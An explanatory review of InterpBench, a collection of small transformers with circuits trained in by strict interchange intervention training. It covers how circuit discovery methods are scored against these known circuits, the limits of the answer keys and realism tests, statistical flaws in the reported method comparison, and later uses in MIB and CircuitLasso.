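# InterpBench: its reception, its limits and what it implies for trusting circuit explanations

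## What InterpBench is and what its authors reported

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal parts do, and in what order, to produce its output. Much of this work on transformers, the networks behind current language models, consists of claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

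InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers whose makers chose the circuits before training. Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) presented it as a way to test circuit discovery methods, the algorithms that propose circuits, against known circuits.

### The missing answer key

Researchers usually support a circuit claim with ablation, in which they overwrite a component's activation (the numbers it passes on) and observe how the network's output changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, while mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. An interchange intervention uses the activation the same component had on a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists activation patching and resampling ablation as other names for this last method.

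Researchers can learn more from these tests than from outputs alone. Evan Anders gives an example in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). A network that adds three numbers gives the same answer whether it starts by adding the first two or the last two. But suppose a researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and replaces its intermediate sum with the one from 10, 20, 30. A network that adds the first two numbers first will then output 30 + 3 = 33, while one that adds the last two first will output 50 + 1 = 51.

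Most circuit papers report faithfulness, meaning how well the proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A circuit can be highly faithful without being the right one, since even the whole network gets a perfect score. The score also depends on which ablation the researcher picked. Ideally, researchers would measure recovery, meaning how closely the proposed circuit matches the true one. But nobody knows the true circuit in a normally trained model, so nobody can check whether the tests identify it.

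Researchers have often used circuits found by hand as a stand-in for ground truth. A common choice is the circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues applied interchange interventions to the model's components one by one, over 10,000 examples, and counted how often the output changed. The average was 2.8 per cent for components in the circuit and 0.9 per cent for the rest, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. Intervening on the first layer's MLP changed the output 99.9 per cent of the time, but the circuit omits this MLP because the study that found the circuit did not examine it. A discovery method that included the MLP would therefore score lower, although including it is quite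 possibly correct.

Another option is to build a network by hand so that its circuit is known from the start. Tracr, a tool by David Lindner and colleagues, does this by compiling a short program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. But the resulting network looks little like a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. It also lacks superposition, the overlapping storage of more features than a network has dimensions, which many researchers expect in trained models. A discovery method could do well on such a network just by selecting the parts that are not zero. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the networks to make them more realistic, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that are entirely zero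 stay in the compressed model.

### Training a chosen circuit into a network

InterpBench keeps Tracr's programs but replaces Tracr's weights with trained ones. It builds on Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). IIT trains a network to reach the right answers through a chosen computation. In that paper's smallest example, a one-layer network already computes logical AND correctly but agrees with the chosen computation on only 81.25 per cent of interchange interventions. One training update raises agreement to 100 per cent.

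In InterpBench, the chosen computation $M^H$ is a Tracr transformer, and the network to be trained, $M^L$, is a new transformer with more components than the computation needs. Gupta and colleagues gave the new model up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually produces one or two, and halved the heads' internal dimension. They then fixed a mapping $\Pi$ that pairs each head in the Tracr model with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP with the MLP in the same layer. The new model's remaining components lie outside the circuit.

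Training draws pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Write $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on $b$ when part $V$ carries the activation it would have had on $s$. The IIT loss makes the same swap in both models and penalises disagreement:

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

Here $V^H$ is a randomly drawn part of the chosen computation, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is its counterpart in the network. "Loss" is cross-entropy for classification tasks and squared error for tasks with numerical answers.

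This formula never intervenes on the components outside the mapping. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose the circuit node computes 3x + 2, the second node computes x, the third computes −x, and the output is their sum. The second and third nodes cancel, so every answer is correct. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the circuit node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14. The chosen computation gives the same result under that swap, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping the second node, which is outside the circuit and should have no effect, changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

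Geiger and colleagues had held that zero IIT loss makes the chosen computation a "constructive abstraction" of the network, a formal relation defined by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Gupta disputes this on a web page about *InterpBench*, arguing that Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers interventions on unmapped nodes, which IIT does not make. The gap matters in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with IIT alone had several influential nodes outside the circuit.

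Their remedy, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), adds a strictness loss. It swaps the activation of a component $V^L$ outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer $y_b$:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

In the example, the 8 in place of 5 would now count against the network. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the untouched network's output with the correct one:

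$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M^L(b)\big)$$

According to Gupta's page, the team also considered freezing the weights outside the circuit or blocking gradients there, but neither worked as well. Under the strict training method, a component outside the circuit may still add a constant to the computation, because swapping a constant for itself has no effect.

For the main models, the IIT and behaviour losses each had a weight of 1, and the strictness loss had a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training stopped when two scores reached 100 per cent on held-out inputs. One was interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the proportion of interchange interventions on which the two models behave alike. The other was its strict counterpart, the proportion of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged.

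Gupta and colleagues trained most of the collection later, using a revised procedure that Anders developed. The original procedure updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, whereas the revised one adds the losses and updates once. It also changes the strictness step. Anders worried that if training disables only one outside component at a time, the others could learn to compensate for it, so the revised version includes each outside component in the swap with a probability of one half. Mixing the subsets is sensible because different subsets expose different faults. In the 3x + 2 network, swapping both stray nodes together gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which hides the fault, while swapping either one alone exposes it.

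The training standard for the later models was also slightly lower. The settings file for one of them, in Hugging Face's *Add new models*, an update to the public repository, allows up to 1,000 passes through the data and lets training stop at 99.9 per cent.

### What the collection contains

Of the 86 models, 85 implement Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs when prompted with examples, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an existing set. The paper's experiments cover 16 of the Tracr-based models and one IOI model. The remaining 69 models came afterwards. Typical tasks are removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence, reporting what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and flagging spam by keyword. Many of the TracrBench programs apply a single function, such as a cosine or a square, to each number in a list.

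The circuits can be very small. For eight of the 16 evaluated models, the paper reports the same value for the most and least influential circuit components under all three kinds of ablation, as it would if the circuit had only one component. A single-component circuit would also fit the tasks, most of which treat each word separately (for example, by checking whether its length is odd or even).

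The IOI model is the most elaborate of those evaluated. It has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified, three-stage version of the GPT-2 circuit. The first stage detects a repeated name, the second passes that information on, and the third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. Each stage corresponds to an entire layer, so the ground-truth circuit is coarser than for the Tracr-based models.

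These models are tiny by the standards of language models. The weights file for one of the 16, in Hugging Face's *InterpBench* repository, is 58.9 kilobytes, so it can hold fewer than 15,000 weights at the usual 32 bits each. Training a model usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card.

### Five discovery methods compared

With an answer key in hand, Gupta and colleagues could measure recovery directly. They compared five methods on the 16 Tracr-based models:

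- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, tests each connection by intervening on it, and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold.
- Node Subnetwork Probing (node SP) learns a mask over components by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours keeping few.
- Edge SP does the same with a mask over connections.
- Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of all connections at once, and so avoids testing them one by one.
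- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) smooths that estimate by combining gradients from several points, ten in this experiment.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit connection above a randomly chosen connection from outside the circuit. Suppose a method scores a network's three circuit connections at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and its five other connections at 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two circuit connections outrank all five of the others and the third outranks two, so 12 of the 15 possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

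Gupta and colleagues reported the following results for ACDC against each other method. The effect size is the chance that one of ACDC's 16 scores, chosen at random, beats a randomly chosen score from the other method. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
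| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

InterpBench's authors concluded that ACDC is significantly better than plain EAP and both forms of SP, and that EAP-IG "is as good as ACDC" on these tasks. The node SP result was new, because an earlier comparison by ACDC's authors, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had rated ACDC and node SP roughly equal.

The paper names the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, but the reported numbers do not fit that test. With 16 scores a side, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.69, not the reported 0.028. The numbers do fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model. That test counts the 65,536 possible combinations of signs for 16 differences, and several of the printed p-values are whole multiples of 1/65,536. The mistake is probably only in the name, and a paired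 test is the better choice anyway because every method ran on the same models. However, the p-values and effect sizes then measure different things. ACDC's lead over edge SP seems to have been fairly consistent from model to model, but small compared with the spread of scores between models. Its effect size is below 0.56, the threshold for a "small" effect on the paper's own scale.

That lead is also not statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. There are ten pairwise comparisons among five methods, and each additional comparison raises the chance that at least one p-value falls below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 here. The p-values for ACDC against node SP and EAP are well below that. The p-value against edge SP is above it, and would also be above the 0.0125 threshold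 that results from counting only the four comparisons in the table.

The claim about EAP-IG has a different weakness. A p-value of 0.099 means that 16 models were not enough to show a difference, which does not show that there is none. Supporting "as good as" would require setting in advance the largest gap that still counts as equal, then showing that the data rule out anything larger. ACDC's effect size is slightly higher against EAP-IG, the supposed tie, than against edge SP, the supposed win. The safest reading of these numbers is that plain EAP came last, node SP trailed ACDC and EAP-IG, and the experiment did not separate ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP.

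Even the clear results partly reflect the set-up. Node SP chooses components, but the scoring is by connection, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as chosen whenever node SP had kept both of its ends. Node SP therefore cannot exclude an unused connection between two circuit components. ACDC and SP also used one pair of error measures as their targets, while EAP and EAP-IG used another. For EAP, the authors found that gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because training had continued until both accuracy scores reached 100 per cent. If so, EAP's last place may be due as much to how these networks were trained as to any fault in the method.

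## Whether the circuits are really known and the models realistic

A score on InterpBench measures how well a method recovers a circuit only if the trained network really uses the circuit listed as correct. The score is relevant to other models only if the network resembles them. Tracr's compiled models meet only the first condition, because their circuits are known with certainty but their weights are unusual. Natural models, which are trained only to do their task, have ordinary weights but unknown circuits.

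### Ablating one component at a time

Gupta and colleagues checked the circuits by intervening on each component of the 16 main Tracr-based models and the IOI model, and counting how often the output changed. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted a shift of at least 0.05 as a change. Components outside the circuit had almost no effect under interchange interventions. In 12 of the 16 Tracr-based models, the largest effect of any such component rounded to zero, and the largest in any model was 9 per cent. In 11 of the 16, swapping any component inside the circuit changed nearly every output. Mean ablation gave almost identical figures for components outside the circuit, although it was never used in training.

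One model has the opposite problem. In case 8 of the paper, where the task is to copy the input, at least one component labelled as part of the circuit has no effect under either kind of ablation. Zeroing it, however, changes about 35 per cent of outputs, so it probably supplies a constant rather than information about the input. A discovery method that left this component out would score lower, even though leaving it out is defensible.

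The results are less clean under zero ablation. In half of the 16 models, zeroing some component outside the circuit changes at least a few outputs. Such a component changes at most about 11 per cent of outputs, except in cases 3 and 4. In case 3, one outside component changes 43 per cent. In case 4, where the network must subtract the fraction of "close" tokens so far from the fraction of "open" ones, the median outside component changes 75 per cent, and one changes every output, which no component inside that circuit does.

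The strictness loss allows components outside the circuit to add constants, which could explain much of this. If such a component adds 0.3 to every answer, interchange interventions and mean ablation leave the 0.3 in place, but zero ablation removes it and shifts every answer. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large zero-ablation effects had small activations that varied little, which fits this explanation. They did not understand the role of one exception, an MLP in case 11. They concluded that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but that the results also fit the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

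### Ablating everything outside the circuit

When all the components outside the circuit were replaced with their averages at once, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in only two of the 16 models, and the median was about 86 per cent. Constant activations cannot explain the drop, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing.

The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its second column shows the largest effect of mean-ablating any one outside component alone.

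| Case and task | Largest single effect | Accuracy with all outside components mean-ablated | Accuracy with all zero-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 9% | 0% | 13.1% |
| 4: fraction of "open" minus fraction of "close" tokens | 0% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| 26: repeat each token a growing number of times | 0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 29: abbreviate each token | 0% | 74.1% | 89.1% |
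| 35: alternate capital letters | 0% | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| 36: classify tokens by their emojis | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 37: reverse each word, with exceptions | 0% | 83.7% | 54.8% |

Case 3 did worst, even though it had the highest strictness weight of all the main models. This was partly because the tolerance was strict. None of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, but 28.9 per cent stayed within 0.1, 84.1 per cent within 0.25 and 98.9 per cent within 0.5, so the network had not collapsed.

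Accuracy at the looser tolerances is weak evidence for the circuit, however. The correct answers in case 3 are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would also score 100 per cent at a tolerance of 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.25, it would be right whenever the true fraction was between 0.25 and 0.75, so an output of 0.5 would count as correct even if only a quarter of the tokens were x.

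Case 29 is in some ways more troubling, because its outputs are categories and no tolerance is involved. Ablating any single component outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged under all three methods, but mean-ablating these components together changes about a quarter of the outputs. Small shifts may be adding up until they change the network's answer, or the components may be redundant, so that the others compensate when one is ablated.

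Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many components at once can push activations off-distribution. Later components then receive combinations of inputs that never occur in normal use, and may fail even if they normally ignore the parts that changed. The table partly supports this. Mean and zero ablation both erase everything the components outside the circuit carry about the input, so if lost information were the whole problem, the two should do equal damage. They do not in cases 29, 35 and 37, so the replacement value also matters. In case 26 the two results are identical, which fits the lost-information explanation better, though it would also happen if the average activations were close to zero.

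A cleaner test would replace the activations of all the components outside the circuit at once, using their activations from a single other input. Each activation would then be one the network produces, and the replaced activations would be consistent with each other. If the output still changed, off-distribution activations would be a much weaker explanation for the change.

The revised training procedure behind the later 69 models swaps random subsets of the outside components together, to guard against what Anders calls backup behaviour. For example, two heads outside the circuit might both duplicate the work of a head inside it, while a later MLP compares all three and ignores any that differs from the other two. Training that swaps one outside head at a time would never penalise this, because two good copies always remain. The revised procedure would swap both outside heads about a quarter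 of the time, leaving only one good copy.

That protection weakens as networks grow. With eight components outside the circuit, all eight change together in only one draw out of 256. Gupta and colleagues reported the combined ablations only for the 16 main models, which they trained with the older method, so those results cannot show how much the revision helped.

### The level of detail in the answer key

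Even a perfect result on these tests would establish the circuit only at the level of whole components. In an attention head, queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Training constrains only the head's output, so two networks could implement the same labelled head with different queries, keys and values. The discovery methods distinguish these parts, so Gupta and colleagues counted a whole head as found if a method had selected any of them. The benchmark therefore cannot measure whether a method identifies the right parts within a head.

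The training losses also constrain the connections between components only indirectly, because training swaps the components' outputs and never cuts individual connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that InterpBench's own evaluator keeps or removes whole components, so it cannot distinguish two circuits that have the same components but different connections. Yet the comparison of the five discovery methods scored them on connections.

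Tracr's circuits are also known from the way the tool writes the weights, whereas SIIT has to train a circuit into the model, and training can fail. When Gupta and colleagues trained seven models from ten random starting points each, for 20 passes through the data, the standard deviation of interchange intervention accuracy averaged 9.4 percentage points. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 candidate tasks from TracrBench and kept only the 8 networks that passed their check on behaviour. The released models passed their own tests, so these failures do not count directly against them. But those tests are the reason to call their circuits known, because SIIT training alone does not guarantee the intended circuit.

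Anders reviewed the models public in 2024 and judged that some did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization", meaning that the network could store an answer for each input. He considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust, but cases 3 and 4 degrade most under combined mean ablation. The circuit may therefore be hardest to identify in the tasks that require real computation.

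A circuit in InterpBench is known relative to a kind of intervention, a set of inputs and a level of detail. For the main models, the intervention is a swap of one component at a time, and the level of detail is the whole attention head or MLP. The inputs are those of the task, since Gupta and colleagues note that components outside the circuit may become active on anything else. Even with these limits, far more is known about these circuits than about those in any natural model. But the limits also mean that when a discovery method disagrees with the answer key, the key is occasionally wrong.

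### Comparing the models with natural ones

The evidence for realism comes from two measurements. Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights in case 3 with those of a natural model trained on the same task, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the second measurement, they ran ACDC at a series of thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. They correlated these accuracies with those of the natural model, averaging over five cases.

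| Model | KL divergence from natural weights (case 3) | Correlation with natural model under ACDC pruning (five cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On both measurements, SIIT models are much closer to natural models than Tracr models are. This addresses the specific complaint about Tracr models, whose weights are mostly zero. Gupta and colleagues also found that ACDC usually recovered circuits at least as well in Tracr models as in SIIT models, so SIIT models are probably a harder test.

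The weight histograms and the accuracy correlation are both weak measures of realism in general, though. A histogram doesn't show where each weight sits, so shuffling the weights within a matrix would leave it unchanged while destroying what the network computes. Similar histograms are also not very surprising, because SIIT and natural models both start from random weights and learn by gradient descent. The correlation measures whether the two models' accuracy rises and falls at the same thresholds, so it could be perfect even if one model stayed 30 points below the other. It also doesn't test whether ACDC keeps the same components in both models.

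Neither measurement used the released models. To make the comparison fair, Gupta and colleagues trained new SIIT models with the same architecture as the Tracr originals and paired each component with its exact counterpart. The released models have additional heads that training forces to have almost no effect. Gupta recalls on his web page about the project that the strictness loss drastically reduced the magnitude of some components outside the circuit. These nearly inactive heads are among the less natural features of the released models, and the realism tests left most of them out.

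The comparison is also with a natural model of the same size, trained on the same toy task. A language model differs from both in ways that matter for circuit discovery. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels 163 components across 84 InterpBench circuits, or about two per circuit. Each network performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many with the same weights, so a discovery method must separate the relevant computation from the rest. With so few features to store, the networks also have little need for superposition. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and left out sparse autoencoders (tools that split activations into many separate features) because the models were too simple to test them.

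Anders tried to close part of this gap by training several circuits into one network. He used four small tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of each input indicated which task to do, and the circuits shared MLPs. He hoped this would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do, but he ran out of time to check.

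The work also shows that realism quickly makes the correct answer harder to define. An interchange intervention between two tasks can give a network a symbol that does not exist in the task it is doing, which leaves the chosen computation with no defined answer. Anders handled this by substituting a random valid symbol.

### Small gradients

The SIIT models are also unusual in having very small gradients. Gupta and colleagues suspected that these had worsened the performance of subnetwork probing as well as EAP.

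A simple case shows how that could happen. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and let $z$ be its margin in favour of the correct one. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

$$L(z) = \ln(1 + e^{-z}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{z}}$$

A very confident network might have $z = 8$, where the gradient is only about −0.000335. If swapping one connection moves $z$ to −8, the network becomes equally confident in the wrong answer and the loss rises by 8. EAP estimates this rise by multiplying the gradient at the starting point by the change in $z$. The result is −16 × −0.000335, or about 0.005, which is roughly 1,500 times too small. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between 8 and −8, some of them on the steep part of the curve, and gets an answer close to 8. This fits the benchmark results, where EAP-IG did far better than EAP.

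Small gradients lower a method's AUROC when the slope at the starting point ranks connections differently from the full swap. Shrinking every score equally would not change AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In subnetwork probing, the penalty for keeping components may also outweigh weak gradients. Language models are often unsure of the next word, so their gradients are less likely to vanish in this way. If so, InterpBench understates how well the simpler gradient-based methods would do on language models.

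Later error counts do not settle the cause on their own. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on 16 InterpBench models, missed connections made up 72 per cent of EAP's errors and 75 per cent of EAP-IG's. Vanishing gradients could produce such misses by making important connections look unimportant. An answer key that includes connections the network barely uses, as case 8's seems to, would also produce them.

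### The trade-off between the two claims

The two claims are also in tension, because SIIT makes the circuit more certain by restricting the components outside it, which ordinary training does not do. IIT leaves those components unrestricted, and Gupta and colleagues think this is probably why IIT models came out slightly closer to natural ones than SIIT models on both realism measurements. They rightly add that the difference is too small to support a firm claim, though it is in the direction one would expect.

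In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Furman warned that interpretability has no equivalent of the public benchmarks that quickly expose bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. He cited a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple, fully understood computer chip and got plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. One of InterpBench's authors asked in reply why researchers should not demand the same kind of test for interpretability, using models whose workings are known. That would reduce many sources of doubt to one problem, making the test model realistic enough. The author described this as the idea behind InterpBench and thought it could still succeed "with better execution".

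Furman agreed that the direction was valuable but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a model realistically do not know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to worry about whether the training or the algorithm is realistic. He did not think the problem was unsolvable. He concluded that nobody should chase a higher InterpBench score the way developers chase scores on tests of general knowledge, and that such benchmarks do not replace ordinary scientific caution.

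The ablation results suggest that the dilemma, if anything, slightly understates the problem with forced training. InterpBench's models lose some realism, and it still isn't completely certain which algorithm they implement. Anders ran into the same difficulty when planning to test sparse autoencoders on his models. If an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the autoencoder might be at fault, or SIIT might not have worked.

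*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied language models deliberately trained to show undesired or unnatural behaviours, which researchers use to test interpretability tools. It reports that, across four families of tools, interpretability depended strongly and unpredictably on training choices, even between models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. Such models usually acquire the behaviour in a separate step at the end of training. Mixing the same material into the earlier post-training phase instead fairly often made the behaviour harder to interpret. These models have no known circuits, so the result does not transfer directly to InterpBench, but it makes it risky to assume that a ranking of methods obtained with one training recipe would hold under another.

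Researchers could train the same circuits in several ways and check whether the ranking of discovery methods stays the same. This would not require any single training method to be fully realistic. Anders suggested starting from a natural model instead. One could take GPT-2 small, whose proposed IOI circuit accounts for most but not all of its behaviour on the task, and fine-tune it until nearly all of the computation runs through that circuit. The network would stay the same size and keep its other abilities and its superposition, although fine-tuning could change those two to an unknown extent.

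## How other researchers received and used InterpBench

### Publication

Gupta and colleagues presented InterpBench at two large machine learning conferences in 2024, first at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML and then, in December, as a full paper in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS.

That track accepts papers whose main contribution is a dataset, benchmark or related tool. Its reviewers consider whether the resource is useful to other researchers, available to them, and documented well enough for them to use. Acceptance suggests that reviewers thought the collection worth having, but it does not show that anyone outside the team retrained the models or checked the answer keys. The published comparison of discovery methods also appears to name the wrong statistical test.

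Evan Anders wrote in 2024 that the paper's reviewers had named sparse autoencoders and polysemanticity (when neurons respond to unrelated things) as promising subjects to study next. He did not say which venue the reviewers were from.

### Where other benchmarks get their answers

Tracr and TracrBench, like InterpBench, provide small, purpose-built networks whose circuits are known. RAVEL, CausalGym and SAEBench use real language models and score something other than a circuit. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing the others. CausalGym tests whether intervening on a feature changes a model's behaviour on grammatical tasks. SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders on a range of tests. FIND gives an interpretability system functions with known definitions instead of language models, and scores the descriptions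 the system writes.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) covers both circuits and variables in real models. One task in its variable track is to find where a language model stores the carry in two-digit addition. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces the values thought to hold the carry with those from a run on 30 + 47, where the carry is zero, and checks whether the answer drops from 42 to 32. On Llama-3.1, the best baseline method produced the predicted answer 66 per cent of the time at its best layer. The method may have found only part of the carry, or Llama-3.1 may not add by carrying. Researchers could largely rule out the second explanation if they knew how the model computed its answer.

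### MIB's known-circuit model

MIB's circuit track scores methods mainly by faithfulness. Since faithfulness depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of a model's connections to all of them, and combines the results into a circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| \, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method returns when limited to a share $k$ of the connections. Its faithfulness $f$ is 1 when it behaves like the full model. Lower CMD is better, and faithfulness above 1 is penalised as much as faithfulness below 1. If faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 20 per cent of the model, and then stays at 1, the CMD is the area of a triangle, 0.1.

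Large circuits dominate this measure, because half of the range lies between 50 and 100 per cent of the connections. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour at 2 per cent of the connections or fewer, and all of it from 5 per cent upwards, its CMD with MIB's ten sizes would still be about 0.03, close to the best scores on GPT-2.

MIB points out that in a real network it is hard to say what the best or worst possible CMD would be. A known circuit makes it possible to measure precision (the share of proposed connections that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's connections that the method finds) instead. Without one, nobody can tell whether a proposed circuit is complete. MIB therefore includes a new IOI model trained by the InterpBench recipe. Training took 70 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. MIB also describes InterpBench's own tasks as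 relatively simple. Gupta and Arcuschin co-wrote MIB, so this was partly the original team continuing its work.

The table compares recovery in the new model with CMD for the same task in two real models. Exact edge patching swaps each connection in turn and measures the effect, which EAP only estimates. Optimal ablation replaces activations with a learned value that disrupts the model as little as possible. Node attribution patching (NAP) is the version of EAP that scores whole components. Information flow routes keep a connection when one component's output resembles the next one's input, and uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over connections.

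| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, interchange intervention | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
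| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| NAP with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC on the known circuit, where it ranks true connections below false ones most of the time. EAP with mean ablation has a mediocre CMD on GPT-2 but the second-best AUROC. EAP-IG-activations does well on both.

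The two columns come from different networks as well as different measures, and only one model has a known circuit, so they don't establish that faithfulness and recovery diverge. MIB also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It suggests a deeper limitation too, which is that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. However, UGS considers many connections at once and did not come top either.

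The Qwen-2.5 column helps to separate these explanations. It uses the same task and measure as the GPT-2 column, but exact patching falls from first place to ninth out of ten. A rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, extends the comparison to all ten methods. The correlation between AUROC on the known circuit and CMD is −0.08 for GPT-2 but 0.62 for Qwen-2.5. For Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task, it is 0.74. The two real models' IOI rankings correlate with each other at only 0.31.

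These figures are rough, because there are only ten methods and four of them tie on GPT-2. But changing the model seems to change the methods' ranking about as much as changing the measure does, so the contrast with GPT-2 is only weak evidence that faithfulness is misleading. Methods that recovered the known circuit also tended to do well on Qwen-2.5, which is mildly encouraging for InterpBench.

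Small differences in the AUROC column probably mean little. Random scores should average 0.5, so a recorded value of 0.44 suggests that chance alone can move the result by several hundredths. MIB found that circuits chosen with interchange interventions had better CMD than those chosen with mean or optimal ablation. It describes this as expected, because the CMD test itself used interchange interventions. The order reversed on AUROC, which involves no ablation at the scoring stage, with 0.73 for interchange interventions against 0.78 and 0.77 for the other two. The gap is too small to settle whether interchange interventions find better circuits or just suit the CMD test, but tests on several models with known circuits could settle it.

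The known circuit had little influence on MIB's overall verdict. MIB rated EAP-IG-inputs best on average based on results in real models, although the method tied for sixth of ten on the known circuit. Later users of MIB could also leave the known circuit out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used MIB's circuit track to test RelP, a replacement for the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG. Its results table covers IOI, arithmetic and the multiple-choice tasks in language models, but not the known circuit. The results therefore support RelP's usefulness for finding faithful circuits, but don't show whether it recovers true ones.

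### CircuitLasso and the 16 models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* made fuller use of the original collection. The paper introduced CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits without intervening on the network at all. It records the components' activations over many inputs in a matrix $H$, then solves

$$\min_A \; \lVert H - A^\top H \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

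where the weights $A$ predict each activation from those computed earlier in the network. The second term penalises non-zero weights, so that only the stronger connections survive. A method that relies on correlations in this way could easily pick up connections that have no causal role, which makes a known circuit a particularly useful test for it.

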